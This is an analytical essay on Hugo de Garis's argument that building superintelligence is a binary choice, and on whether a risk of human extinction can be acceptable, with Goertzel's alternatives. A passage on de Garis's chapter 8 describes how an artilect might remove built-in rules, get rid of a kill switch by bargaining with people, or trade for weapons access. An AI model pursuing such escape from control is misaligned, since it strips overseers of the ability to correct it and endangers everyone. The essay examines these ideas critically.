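# Is building superintelligence a yes-or-no choice, and can a risk of human extinction be acceptable?

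## The two questions and where they come from

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist who spent most of the 1990s building "artificial brains" in Japan, has argued since 1989 that the main political conflict of this century will be between people who want to build machines vastly more intelligent than humans and people who want to forbid them because they might kill everyone. The opening chapter of his draft book *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001) ends with the slogan "Do we build gods, or do we build our potential exterminators?"

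Oddly, the slogan omits the option of building nothing. Gods and exterminators are two possible results of building, and one machine could well be both. De Garis mentions refusal a few pages earlier, writing that the decision has a "binary answer", to build or not, and that deciding to build means accepting the risk that the machines will wipe us out. That passage raises two questions. The first is whether humanity's only relevant options are to build superintelligence or not to build it. The binary claim is that they are. The second is a moral question, whether anything can justify a risk of human extinction.

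The answers to the two questions appear in every combination. De Garis, a self-described Cosmist "deep down", thinks there are two options and the risk is worth running. The opponents in his forecast, the Terrans, agree about the options but refuse the risk. Their closest real counterpart at the time was Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threaten to make humans an endangered species. Spike Jones, a contributor to a transhumanist mailing list, rejected the two-way choice but was ready to live with the danger. In a 1999 thread, *Re: Artilects & stuff*, Jones asked which team suited someone who thought the machines "dangerous as all hell" but impossible to stop forever, and so thought responsible people had better build them carefully. The signers of the *Statement on Superintelligence*,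 which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, reject both the two-way choice and the risk. They want a conditional ban that lasts until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it.

Answering one question doesn't settle the other, but it changes what is at stake. If refusal is the only alternative, building has to be better than life without superintelligence. People would still face some yearly chance of death, or of extinction, if nobody built it, and this is called the background risk. If a slower or safer way of building exists, building recklessly has to be better than that too, which is a harder test to meet. Some people would not wait for these comparisons and appeal instead to the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established its probability.

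### The machines and the camps

Superintelligence means a machine intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. De Garis uses the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a far more capable machine. In a 2008 conference paper that shares the book's title, he puts the human brain at about 10¹⁶ bit operations a second and an asteroid-sized artilect at 10⁵², a ratio of 10³⁶. These figures count only raw bit flips, and he grants that someone would still have to make the hardware intelligent. The exact figure matters little, because a machine could fall short of it by thirty orders of magnitude and still outthink every person alive.

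The camps are named for their attitude to the artilect. Cosmists would build artilects, Terrans would forbid them, and Cyborgs would become them by gradually adding components to their own brains. De Garis wavers over whether Cyborgs are a third party or a branch of the Cosmists, and he expects Terrans to see no difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect.

Cyborgs are the camp closest to transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing and death. But transhumanism is about what people do to themselves, so someone can want a cure for ageing and memory implants and still be terrified of a separate machine that is more capable than any human.

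### From resurrecting the dead to building gods

Cosmism is an older idea than the artilect and harder to define. It is a family of views that hold that humanity's proper aim is to spread mind into the universe. Writers differ on whose mind should spread and what happens to everyone else.

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian religious thinker who regarded death as an insult to humanity, is usually named as the founder of Cosmism. Mikhail Epstein (2021) describes his programme, the "common cause", in Filosofia's *Cosmism*. Fedorov believed that Christians should use technology to resurrect the dead bodily on Earth instead of waiting for the Last Judgement. He thought sons owed it to their fathers, who gave them life, to revive them. Museums would double as laboratories, where knowledge of the dead would be used to re-create them. After the conquest of death, people would no longer need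 to procreate, but they would need room for every generation that had ever lived, so Fedorov wanted to settle space.

The scientists who were later also classed as Russian cosmists mostly left out the resurrection. Aleksandrov's *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism* names Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Vladimir Vernadsky among those who did not support it. Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), who worked out the basic equation of rocket flight, thought every atom was alive and conscious. He believed nobody needs to be resurrected, because the atoms outlive the body and seek a better one. Vernadsky (1863–1945), a geochemist, treated human thought as a force in the evolution of the planet. In Epstein's account, both shared Fedorov's conviction that the human mind can and must take charge of nature and transform its laws.

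De Garis's Cosmists share a name and an interest in space with the Russian cosmists, but not much else. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written in May 1989, already used "Cosmists" for those who would let the machines evolve as they wish. De Garis chose the word because advanced artilects would probably not stay on this "provincial little planet". None of the article's ten references is to a Russian cosmist. Fedorov wanted the universe for all people, including the dead, whereas de Garis wants it for the machines. His Cosmists would risk everyone alive, and his 2001 draft has them regard the annihilation of humanity as unimportant beside the creation of artilects. Tsiolkovsky is a little closer to de Garis, since he favoured eugenics and the disposal of "inferior" forms of life, but he hoped space would bring the perfection of the human race, not its replacement.

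The idea began with de Garis (1989), whose *AI Magazine* article *What If AI Succeeds?* asked who or what would be the dominant species and called for a world conference on the matter. It reached a wider public over the 1990s. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and asked whether people could avoid it or, failing that, steer events so as to survive. In 1997 *Wired* interviewed de Garis, and Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarized his view for other transhumanists: Cosmists would flee into space to build their machines and Terrans would chase them. Finney noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined a similar split, but with the machines in space leaving Earth alone for a while.

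De Garis narrowed the question to a two-way choice over time. In the 1990 article he still considered a moratorium, and also sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to "suffer the consequences". By the 2001 draft of the book, which came out in 2005, he treated the answer as binary. He also used a slightly shortened version of the slogan as the title of an essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, in which he sees no way to avoid a war that kills billions.

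Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and a friend of de Garis, then used the word more optimistically. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) defines cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos, and admits to choosing the name for lack of a better one. He expects some people to merge with technology while others remain human with far more options. Like Fedorov, he also expects science eventually to resurrect the dead, in his case by "copying them to the future". Rather than answer a hard dilemma with yes or no, Goertzel advises changing the technology or the perspective until the dilemma is obsolete.

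Goertzel dates the word to the Russian cosmists of the "mid-1800's", but that can't be right for the only one he names, Tsiolkovsky, who was a child until the 1870s. He also writes that everyone who has used the word is "pushing in the same general direction". This overstates their agreement, because a doctrine of resurrecting every human has a different aim from one that can treat human extinction as acceptable, even if the two share views about space.

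Russians still argue over the legacy of cosmism. Aleksandrov accuses Fedorov's modern followers of presenting transhumanism as Christianity. The Conversation's *Russian cosmism* describes how the Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank, promotes cosmism as Russia's alternative to Western theories of modernisation.

### Three things called extinction

"Wipe out the human species" can mean at least three different events, all of which appear in de Garis's draft.

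De Garis thinks the dispute over artilects will end in a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, in which humanity "kills itself off (or almost)" to avoid being killed by machines. The bleakest outcome is that the war kills everyone before anyone has finished an artilect, leaving Earth with neither people nor artilects.

Another possibility is that everyone dies and machines take humanity's place. The Terrans' central fear is that the artilects will come to see people as pests, much as people see mosquitoes, and get rid of them. Intelligence would continue without humans and perhaps spread through the galaxy.

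The last possibility, which requires no killing, is that people change themselves bit by bit until what remains is no longer human. De Garis imagines a mother who adds advanced computing matter the size of a grain of sugar to her newborn's brain. The child still looks human, but only about a trillionth of its thinking is human. De Garis says she has in effect "killed" her baby. A Cyborg would agree with him on every physical fact but deny that anybody had died, and would say she has given the child a splendid start in life.

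Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies, whether or not machines or altered descendants survive. This includes the first two endings. It includes gradual change only if the last unaltered people die out, not if living people alter themselves and carry on. The definition leaves out what comes afterwards because that is what is in dispute. A successor is a being or civilisation that replaces humanity and might carry on what was valuable in it, and much of the Cosmist case depends on artilects being worthy successors. No Cosmist has any reason to welcome the ending with nobody left. But by de Garis's own account, the attempt to build artilects could cause it, so the prospect of worthy successors does not justify the whole risk.

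### Who counts

How bad extinction would be also depends on whose interests go into the sum, and here moral philosophers have two broad answers.

On a person-affecting view, we judge an outcome by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. If a couple could have a happy child but decide not to, nobody is worse off, because the child never exists. So on this view there is nothing to regret on the child's behalf.

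An impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who might ever exist, including people whose existence depends on the choice. Suppose a hundred islanders can either live to 80 and leave no children, or live to 75 and be followed by ten generations of a hundred people who also live to 75. If the islanders don't mind being childless, the person-affecting view favours the extra five years. The simplest impersonal view adds up the years of good life and favours having descendants, since that gives 82,500 years rather than 8,000.

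De Garis reasons in something like the impersonal way when he explains why he is a Cosmist. He imagines a visitor to Earth three billion years ago who tampers with the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything more complex. There would be no plants, no animals and no Beethoven's Ninth. No bacterium would have missed the symphony, and de Garis concedes that the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic" for the bacteria. If the loss was a tragedy, it was a tragedy for beings who never came to exist. But the parable is more about greatness than welfare, and a person can care about every possible future life without caring whether any of them includes writing symphonies.

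Each view has supporters who disagree about whose welfare counts. Someone who counts only present people may want superintelligence soon, if it could cure whatever would otherwise kill them. Someone who counts all future people may regard extinction as the worst possible outcome, or may also count the machines' welfare and favor building superintelligence despite the risk.

### Why it matters now

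In 2001 de Garis did not expect to live to see an artilect and thought the issue would fall to his grandchildren. He judged it premature to stop the research, but wanted people to debate it thoroughly well before the machines were imminent. Large companies now name superintelligence as a goal. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the essay *Reflections* (January 2025) that the company was beginning to aim for it, and in June 2025 Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Future of Life Institute published its call for a ban that October, so supporters and opponents are having de Garis's debate while companies are already pursuing superintelligence.

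## De Garis's case that humanity must either build or refuse

The fullest version of the argument is in the 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, which de Garis labelled "Second Version". He may have changed details before the book came out, though Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006) quotes a passage from the published book that opens with the same words as the draft. De Garis makes the argument in pieces over several chapters and never sets it out step by step. In order, the steps are:

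1. People will be able to build artilects, probably this century.
2. Nobody can predict how an advanced artilect will treat human beings.
3. So anyone who builds artilects creates a risk of human extinction that nobody can rule out.
4. Humanity can either build artilects or not build them.
5. So a decision to build is a decision to accept the risk of extinction.

The argument so far doesn't imply that anyone should refuse to build artilects. A Cosmist and a Terran can both accept every line of it, and de Garis expects them to. They disagree about whether anything could be worth the risk, so the Cosmist needs a further premise about how valuable artilects would be.

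### Why nobody could predict an artilect

De Garis expected computers to store one bit of information on a single atom by about 2020. Commercial chips missed that date by a wide margin, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He accepts that critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose may be right that a conscious, intelligent machine needs more than computing power. But he argues that nature already assembles molecules into babies, who grow up conscious and intelligent, so it must be possible, and science can copy the process. Babies prove that matter can reach human intelligence, but not that it can go trillions of times further, though a machine could be dangerous without going that far.

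De Garis's claim about unpredictability comes from his own work building artificial brains by what he calls evolutionary engineering. The engineer starts with a set of circuits, scores each one on how well it produces a desired behaviour, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. He then joins many of the resulting modules into a larger system. Since the engineer only needs the score, a circuit can become more complicated than anything a person could design, but its maker doesn't know how it works. A patient person could trace what a single module does, but that would be little help in predicting the next one, let alone thousands wired together. De Garis thinks a brain with 10¹⁵ connections is too complicated to build in any other way.

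De Garis was wrong about the method. Engineers train today's large neural networks mostly by gradient descent, which adjusts the connections a little at a time to improve a score. But his worry still applies, because engineers choose the score but don't design the circuit.

Readers of his early essays sent in proposals for making artilects safe, and de Garis answers several of them in chapter 8. One reader suggested building respect for humanity into the machines' most basic software, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. De Garis replies that random changes would alter the circuits in later generations, and that a clever enough machine could remove the rule. Another reader wanted a bomb inside every artilect. He says that might work on a single isolated machine, but not on a network that millions of people depend on for their living, because destroying it would ruin them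 too. The bomb would also give the machine a reason to get rid of it, perhaps by offering somebody a cure for cancer. He argues that keeping artilects away from weapons would fail for a similar reason, since a machine with something valuable to trade could bargain for access, and a machine with no contact with the world would be no use to anyone. He also doubts that factory tests would be enough, because a machine could become uncontrollable during the test.

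These replies show that each safeguard could fail, but not that prediction is impossible. Human brains are also products of evolution that nobody fully understands, yet people predict their friends' behaviour well enough to lend them money. De Garis himself says that a builder can gain experience of an artificial brain by watching it. His better point is that the machine, unlike a friend, could redesign itself to be perhaps a trillion times more powerful, and experience of the earlier version may then be worthless.

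A bigger gap in the argument is that de Garis never says how large the risk is. He writes that the chance of artilects exterminating humanity "may be remote", but that nobody can exclude it. Nobody could exclude a chance of one in a trillion or a chance of nine in ten, yet most people would treat the two very differently. His Terrans would treat them the same because they accept only a risk of zero, and his Cosmists would do so because they think artilects are so valuable that the size of the risk hardly matters.

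### Why a Cosmist would accept the risk

De Garis gives six arguments for Cosmism. Two of them, if correct, show that artilects will be hard to stop rather than that anyone should build them, and he more or less admits this by calling them "passive". One is that millions of people will come to earn their living from artificial brains. The other is that neither the United States nor China will dare let its rival get ahead in intelligent weapons. His appeal to human nature has the same problem. He thinks evolution has made people curious and ambitious, and that people in a rich, peaceful world would become so bored that they would need a goal this large. But an evolved desire, such as the desire for revenge, doesn't by itself justify acting on it.

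De Garis considers the scale of the cosmos the strongest reason to build artilects. Humans live for about eighty years on one planet, circling one of 200 billion stars in one of billions of galaxies. He thinks they are too short-lived and too stupid to take part in anything larger. An artilect could live forever, travel, and learn things that no human brain could hold. On a cosmic scale, he thinks, humanity's disappearance wouldn't matter.

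The universe is presumably indifferent to artilects too. If its indifference makes human lives unimportant, it makes artilects' lives unimportant as well, and refusing to build them can't be the "cosmic tragedy" that de Garis says it would be. He could reply that size and lifespan matter in themselves. But he also thinks it almost certain that countless other civilisations have already built artilects. In that case, Earth's artilects would add little to those that already exist, whereas humanity, as far as anyone knows, exists only on Earth.

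The religious argument is more personal. De Garis regards traditional religions as superstition, but as he grew older and his friends began to die, he found that he shared the hunger behind them. The artilect is a god he can believe in, because engineers could build it and nothing in physics forbids it. He compares it to a pyramid, something magnificent to leave behind. This would understandably move him to devote his life to the work, but it is not much of an argument to people who don't share his faith and could die as a result.

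His parable of the bacteria is a better argument because it doesn't depend on religious feelings. Most readers will feel that something goes badly wrong when the visitor stops complex life from evolving. De Garis then asks them to put humanity in the bacteria's place. He says we could no more understand the artilects' equivalent of the Ninth than a mouse could understand general relativity, so our inability to imagine it is no argument against it.

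The two cases differ in three important ways. As far as anyone knows, bacteria have no feelings, plans or view about their future, so they lost nothing they could mind losing when animals arrived, but eight billion people would mind. Bacteria also survived. Animals ate them in vast numbers, but they still live almost everywhere on Earth, including inside humans. If the parable supports anything, it supports a future in which artilects and humans both exist, which nobody needs persuading to accept. Finally, the visitor permanently prevents complex life from appearing. The parable is therefore an argument against refusing forever, and someone who found it completely convincing could still want to wait two hundred years before building artilects.

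### What one artilect is supposed to be worth

The parable suggests that artilects would be worth a great deal. Elsewhere, de Garis writes that his Cosmists believe one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion (10²⁴) human beings. He doesn't explain the number, but it probably comes from his estimates of computing speed.

In the 2008 paper, de Garis estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, based on about 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to some 10⁴ others, with every connection signalling at most ten times a second. A hand-held artilect would have about 10²⁴ atoms, each storing one bit and able to switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ of a second). That comes to 10³⁹ operations a second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰. Dividing 10⁴⁰ by 10¹⁶ gives 10²⁴, the number of people that one artilect is supposed to be worth. He probably derived the artilect's worth from its speed, though he never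 says so.

De Garis gives a different number in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, from the same year as the draft. There, one artilect is worth a trillion trillion trillion people, or 10³⁶, which is a trillion times larger. This happens to match the ratio he later gave for an asteroid-sized machine, although the essay's own figures for such a machine give a ratio of 10³⁹.

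Even the smaller number has startling consequences. Suppose that building is certain to kill all eight billion people now alive, and has only some chance *p* of producing a single artilect. If one artilect is worth 10²⁴ people, then building comes out ahead whenever

*p* × 10²⁴ > 8 × 10⁹, that is, whenever *p* > 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

So a chance of success of roughly one in a hundred trillion (10⁻¹⁴) would be enough to outweigh the lives of everyone on Earth. Even if extinction also prevented ten thousand trillion (10¹⁶) future lives, the necessary chance would rise only to about one in a hundred million. With the essay's larger number, that chance would be far smaller still.

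Under this weighting, the danger of artilects no longer affects the decision to build them. Even if a Terran proved that building them carried a 99% risk of extinction, a Cosmist who used the weighting would give the same answer as before. The book's reasoning about evolved circuits and kill switches is therefore irrelevant to that Cosmist's decision. Anyone who rejects the weighting needs some other reason to accept the risk.

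De Garis himself doesn't seem to fully accept this valuation of artilects over people. In chapter 8, he says he isn't the kind of fanatic who could calmly sacrifice a billion lives for one advanced artilect. But if one artilect were worth a trillion trillion people, it would be worth a thousand trillion times as much as the lives lost, and refusing the trade would be absurd. He also says he would have to search his heart about whether to carry on if he knew for certain that billions would die. His "cold Cosmist side" would go ahead, he says, but the idea is "totally repulsive" to him as a human being. Yet in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he writes, in his own voice, that the loss of humanity would be less significant than the artilects never being born. He calls this monstrous "in human terms" but doesn't retract it.

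Processing speed can measure worth only if speed brings intelligence and intelligence brings worth. De Garis concedes that speed does not always bring intelligence, writing in 2008 that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's processing rate but far from intelligent by human standards. If speed measured worth, switching off one of those machines would have been nearly as bad as killing a person. The claim that intelligence brings worth is just as doubtful, because murdering Einstein's less intelligent neighbours would have been as wrong as murdering him.

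De Garis also expresses an artilect's superiority by comparing it with human thinking. An eighty-year human life contains about 10²⁵ operations, so an asteroid-sized machine running at 10⁵⁵ operations a second could process the equivalent of 10³⁰ lives every second. In one second, it could also do 10²⁰ times as much thinking as ten billion people do in ten years. He gets all of these comparisons by dividing the same estimate of speed by some human quantity, so they are not independent evidence.

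The comparison with lives does at least involve something people care about. If a machine really contained vast numbers of good lives, anyone who wants as much good life as possible would have a reason to build it. But a machine could process the equivalent of a life without living one. De Garis expects artilects to spend their time on thoughts humans couldn't follow, and he gives no reason to think they would enjoy them.

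### Are there really only two options?

De Garis is right that, by any given date, somebody either has or hasn't built a particular artilect. The same is true of any bridge, but engineers still have to decide whether to build it now or in ten years, whether to test the design, and whether to make it only as strong as the traffic requires or much stronger.

De Garis can ignore such differences because he sorts the options by whether the risk is zero. If nobody can fully predict an artilect, every way of building one carries some risk, so he treats them all as the same option. If the *size* of the risk matters, they are different options. Hardly anyone would be indifferent between a hurried project with a one in two chance of killing everyone and a careful one with a one in a million chance, though both count as "building". To restore the two-way choice, de Garis would have to show that care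 makes no real difference, but his replies about safeguards show only that care can't bring the risk to zero.

"Not building" is a mixture too, because it includes "not yet" and "never", which are very different policies. People who say no this year can say yes next year, but they may be unable to reverse a yes if the machine turns out to be as powerful as de Garis expects. This gives even a Cosmist a reason to wait. De Garis says it would be a tragedy if humanity never built artilects, not if it built them late, and a machine expected to last billions of years would lose very little by being built a century later.

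De Garis answers that waiting can't go on forever and that a yes-or-no decision must come "at some point". In his forecast, banning artilects doesn't get rid of the people who want them. They go underground, each defeat produces a new generation of them, and after several rounds they win. He has a point that bans are hard to keep. If a ban had a 99% chance of surviving each year, it would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a century. But if no ban can last, humanity can't refuse forever, and his choice between building and refusing becomes a choice between building sooner and building later.

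His other predictions also cast doubt on the choice. He writes that there's a "kind of cosmic inevitability" about artilects, which is hard to reconcile with his wish to warn the public so that humanity has the chance to stop them. In an interview that Index's *Az emberiség túlélése a tét* (2023) reports, he says people must either halt the development of AI, which he calls unrealistic, or accept that humans will fall to second place. If halting it is unrealistic, people have little real choice. The second option is also milder than it was in the draft, because humans could fall to second place without dying out. Chimpanzees have long been in a much worse position than second and still exist, though few people would want to be in their situation.

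Refusing to build would not bring the risk of extinction to zero either. De Garis says that never building is the only certain way to keep the risk at zero, but this is true only of the risk from artilects. He recognises elsewhere that a nuclear war could break out for reasons unrelated to machines. He also says that trying to enforce a refusal could start a war that kills almost everyone. The relevant comparison is therefore between the chance of extinction if people build and the chance if they refuse, and De Garis estimates neither.

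### What he concedes

De Garis says that he paints the two camps in black and white "for dramatic effect", and that most people probably sympathise with both to differing degrees. He thinks the balance of these sympathies will shape the century, but insists that the decision itself must be either to build superintelligence or to refuse.

Even so, in 2001 he himself advised carrying on with the research and starting the debate, which is neither building nor refusing. He thought artificial brains would take over boring and dangerous jobs for the next thirty or forty years, and people could decide when machines threatened to become much cleverer. A government could follow this policy instead of banning the research or racing to finish it, and the policy would have its own dangers and benefits, even if, as De Garis would presumably say, it only postponed the choice.

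The plan depends on enough warning. De Garis calls the gap between the first signs of real machine intelligence and its explosive growth the "climbing time". He thought it would last decades and that the public would need only five or ten years to react. If it lasted only a few years, he admits, there would be no time for a proper debate or for the war he predicts. He also doubted that machines would reach human intelligence within fifty years. That timeline already looks much too slow, and he seems to have changed his mind. In the interview that Index reports, he describes systems like ChatGPT as idiot savants, very good at one thing but without a broad understanding of the world, and expects AI to overtake people in the foreseeable future.

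He made the opposite mistake about the debate, expecting it much too early. In the draft he predicts a vigorous argument among intellectuals before 2010. Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, reports that he then expected the question to be mainstream by 2014, helped by a Hollywood film he consulted on. People who wait for a public debate before deciding can therefore find that the machines are built first.

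De Garis is open about how torn he is. He presented both sides for about ten years, until his friends called him a hypocrite for asking everyone else to choose, and he chose Cosmism. But he also describes a recurring nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants, and he sums up his position as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. He thinks billions of people will come to feel the same way, and that this will make the conflict more bitter. Their ambivalence could just as well make the conflict milder, because people who see the appeal of both sides are likely to support delays, limits and compromises and unlikely to join a war of extermination.

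### Eight ways out, and the war

De Garis ends Chapter 8 by asking whether humanity can avoid a catastrophe. He lists eight ways it might, hopes the list is reasonably comprehensive, and finds none credible enough to rely on.

| Way out | Why de Garis rejects it |
|---|---|
| The Terrans quickly kill all the Cosmists, a few million people, and save everyone else. | The Cosmists will see the artilects coming first, and both sides will have time to prepare. |
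| People get used to artilects, which outgrow them and leave Earth. | This is plausible, but the artilects could turn on people at any moment, and Terran leaders would not take the risk. |
| Early experiments go so badly that nobody wants to be a Cosmist. | A few hundred diehards would be enough to build artilects. |
| Everyone becomes a Cyborg, so no Terrans remain. | Millions would refuse, and some countries would change faster than others, which would frighten the Terrans even more. |
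| The Cosmists escape into deep space and die there. | They would plan too carefully to die of their own mistakes, and the Terrans would hunt them down. |
| The Cosmists escape and build artilects, which leave the solar system. | This might really happen, but billions of Terrans would out-invent a small colony and catch it. |
| The Cosmists escape and build artilects, which die out or kill each other. | The Terrans would not stake human survival on that hope. |
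| The Cosmists escape and build artilects, which far more advanced alien machines then destroy. | Such aliens would find the artilects more interesting than humans, and would probably help them. |

De Garis is right to reject some of these. Nobody should plan on a rescue by aliens, and a plan that begins by killing a few million people would itself be a catastrophe. But he calls the peaceful departure of the artilects "definitely plausible", and rejects it only because he thinks Terran leaders wouldn't wait to find out whether it would happen. In that case frightened people would cause the disaster, rather than the machines. Anything that made people less frightened, such as good evidence that a particular machine was safe, would make a peaceful departure more likely.

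The list also omits the options most people would think of first: an agreement between governments to wait, enforced by inspections; a period of research into making machines more predictable; and a project that goes ahead only after passing some test. De Garis does discuss a global ban in his chapter on the war, where he expects countries to disagree over it and builders to evade it. When a correspondent suggests stopping just short of artilects, he replies mainly by praising what artilects could be. In nearly every scenario he considers, one side has to disappear, through death, conversion or departure. It's not surprising that he didn't find a compromise, since he had already assumed that the two sides couldn't live with one.

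That assumption leads to his best-known prediction, a war between Cosmists and Terrans that kills billions. The figure has a very weak basis. In the 2008 paper, de Garis plots about 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, then extends the line until it reaches billions. Three wars, chosen because they were huge, can't show how many people will die in a fourth, let alone that it will happen or what it will be about.

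Goertzel, who knew de Garis, didn't believe in the war either. In a profile titled *Hugo de Garis*, written around 2001, he says he expects any future world war to be about religion, money and national pride. But he calls the dilemma "real and inescapable", and expects people to argue about it for the next century in a messier form than de Garis imagines, mixed up with all their other quarrels.

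## Cosmists and transhumanists who see more than two choices

Around 2001, Goertzel called de Garis's dilemma inescapable, but three years later he was treating it as a question with more than two answers. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) asks how people should approach a "Transcension", his word for a change in the basic nature of life and mind caused by technology. It could arrive in decades or in ten thousand years. He expects the main cause to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle any subject at least as well as a person, because such machines would make most of the other inventions.

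### When the choice would be binary

How many options people have depends, for Goertzel, on how far their decisions now affect what follows. He lists three possibilities:

- Many very different futures could follow a Transcension, and what people do now helps to determine which one they get.
- Mind and reality will settle into the same state whatever people do.
- Plenty of other minds have already been through a Transcension, and humans will merely join them in a world that already exists. How humans get there won't matter much to that world.

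If everything ends in the same state, or if humans are latecomers to somebody else's world, the only moral question is whether a Transcension would be better than life without one. People should seek it if so and avoid it if not, which makes de Garis's two-way choice correct. But if many futures are possible, some may be better than no Transcension and others worse, so people must also decide which kinds to seek. Goertzel says he has no idea how probable each possibility is.

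So the binary claim holds only if how people build superintelligence makes no important difference to what they get. De Garis never states this condition, though he comes close when he says that random changes would eventually alter any rule of respect for humans. If so, it hardly matters which rule the builders start with. But his main argument, that nobody can predict an artilect, doesn't establish the condition, because people can influence what they can't predict. Parents, for example, can improve their child's chances of a good life without knowing what the child will be doing at forty.

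Even if the outcome were fixed, people could still choose how to reach it, and one way might kill far more of them than another. Goertzel ignores this because he compares only the end states. People who had to live through the transition would probably care more than he does about how it happened.

His own view lies between having influence over such an AI and having none. A self-improving AI would rewrite itself repeatedly, and he thinks "Don't kill humans" is about as unlikely to survive this as "Don't eat yellow snow". He expects abstract principles to last longer, and suggests testing this hunch on simple self-modifying machines. In effect, he accepts de Garis's objection to built-in rules and looks for a principle general enough to escape it, but the more general a principle is, the less it protects humans in particular.

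### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

Goertzel then narrows the practical options to two, which he calls "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". AI Buddha is a machine that improves itself until it is vastly superintelligent, guided by a principle he calls Voluntary Joyous Growth. AI Big Brother, which he also calls the Singularity Steward, is a stable ruler designed to keep human life roughly as it is, with less disease and hunger, and to stop anyone from creating dangerous technology. It would be a bit smarter than people and would try to become smarter only if something like an alien invasion made this necessary. He thinks it would be much easier to engineer than AI Buddha because it only has to stay the same.

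The steward would search enormous amounts of surveillance data for plotters. Goertzel imagines that it might also scan brains all over the world for murderous thoughts, or for thoughts about building self-modifying AI, and in extreme cases alter the brains of rebellious researchers. He dislikes this but says it may be the best option if nobody can work out soon enough what self-improving machines are likely to do. In a happier version of this future, people live in small city-states with like-minded neighbours and have everything they need, while the steward and a few scientists study the Transcension very slowly. The Transcension would go ahead only if the steward and the vast majority of humans agreed.

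Goertzel takes such a drastic idea seriously because he thinks the present situation is unsafe too. Technology may eventually make it easy for a moderately intelligent person to destroy all life on Earth, and somebody may well do it. He doubts that people will follow Joy's advice to give up dangerous technologies, because each step brings benefits they want. He is equally doubtful that education can make people nicer, and attributes this doubt partly to having been raised among Marxists. Ordinary safeguards might protect against some technologies, as the scarcity of bomb-grade material does against nuclear weapons, but one hard-to-guard technology would be enough to kill everyone.

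He proposes putting off the choice while researchers study AI below the human level as quickly as care allows, publish their findings, and educate the public about it. If self-modifying AGI then looked too frightening, they would build the steward and go slowly. If the danger looked acceptable compared with the other dangers, they would build AGI as fast as possible and teach it good values. In either case, he says, they should hope for the best.

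Both branches of this plan end with somebody building a machine more intelligent than people. De Garis could fairly object that he asked whether to build one, and Goertzel has answered how. But the two machines are very different. The steward is close to what a Terran wants because it would stop everyone from building artilects, although Terrans would have to trust the steward itself.

### Happiness, growth and choice

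Goertzel arrives at the three parts of Voluntary Joyous Growth by considering what goes wrong without each. If the only aim were as much happiness as possible, the best universe might be a single endless wave of ecstasy containing no people, no thoughts and nothing else of interest. He calls this the problem of the "universal orgasm". He therefore adds growth, defined broadly as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe, which would require even this ecstasy to keep getting more complex.

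Goertzel admits that a universe run on happiness and growth alone probably wouldn't keep the human race going, since people are far from maximally happy and are "basically begging to be transcended". The two values would also permit a machine to kill unhappy or unproductive minds painlessly and replace them with better ones. He therefore adds choice, meaning that sentient beings should be free to decide their own destiny, including to be miserable or to stagnate.

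Choice is what protects people, but Goertzel treats it as one of three quantities to weigh against each other, not as an absolute right. When two beings want incompatible things, he sides with the one whose choice would bring more happiness and growth to the universe. This rule may not protect the weaker party. If everyone on Earth wants to keep the planet and a superintelligence wants it as raw material, the superintelligence can presumably make more complicated patterns out of it than people can, and perhaps happier ones.

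A simple formula shows the difficulty. Write the value of an outcome as *aH* + *bG* + *cC*, where *H*, *G* and *C* are the amounts of happiness, growth and choice and *a*, *b* and *c* are their weights. People keep the planet only if

*c* × (choice lost by taking it) > *a* × (happiness gained) + *b* × (growth gained).

The left side is limited because it depends largely on how many people object, while the right side can rise with the machine's abilities. So whatever fixed weight Goertzel gives to choice, a capable enough machine could make the right side exceed the left. He doesn't propose a weight.

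He considers a stronger version, which puts choice first and uses happiness and growth only to settle conflicts. But humans would need protection in exactly those conflicts, so this version wouldn't help them much. He prefers the original for a different reason, which is that minds with complete freedom of choice might all retire into private video games and stay there unhappily for eternity. He also describes a view that would keep the human race in existence even if every human wanted to become something else, and says he knows of no serious transhumanist who holds it.

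*A Cosmist Manifesto*, which came six years later, has a chapter on whether Cosmism favours human extinction. Goertzel answers that it doesn't, because abolishing humans by force would violate their choice. He would let people remain "legacy humans" provided they don't reduce the joy, growth and choice of others. But if he had to choose between a static, depressing, fascist world of humans and a joyful, growing, free world without any, he would pick the world without humans. He thinks this situation is extremely unlikely to arise.

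Goertzel's choice is easy because the humans in it are miserable. A choice between a fairly happy human world and a more magnificent one without people would be harder, and much closer to what de Garis is asking. Goertzel avoids a similar question elsewhere in the book. When asked whether he would stop work if he knew that AI would directly harm a massive number of people, he replied that people can find a better path, which is also his general advice on dilemmas. This is good advice for an engineer who still has time to look, but Goertzel doesn't say what he would do if he found no better path.

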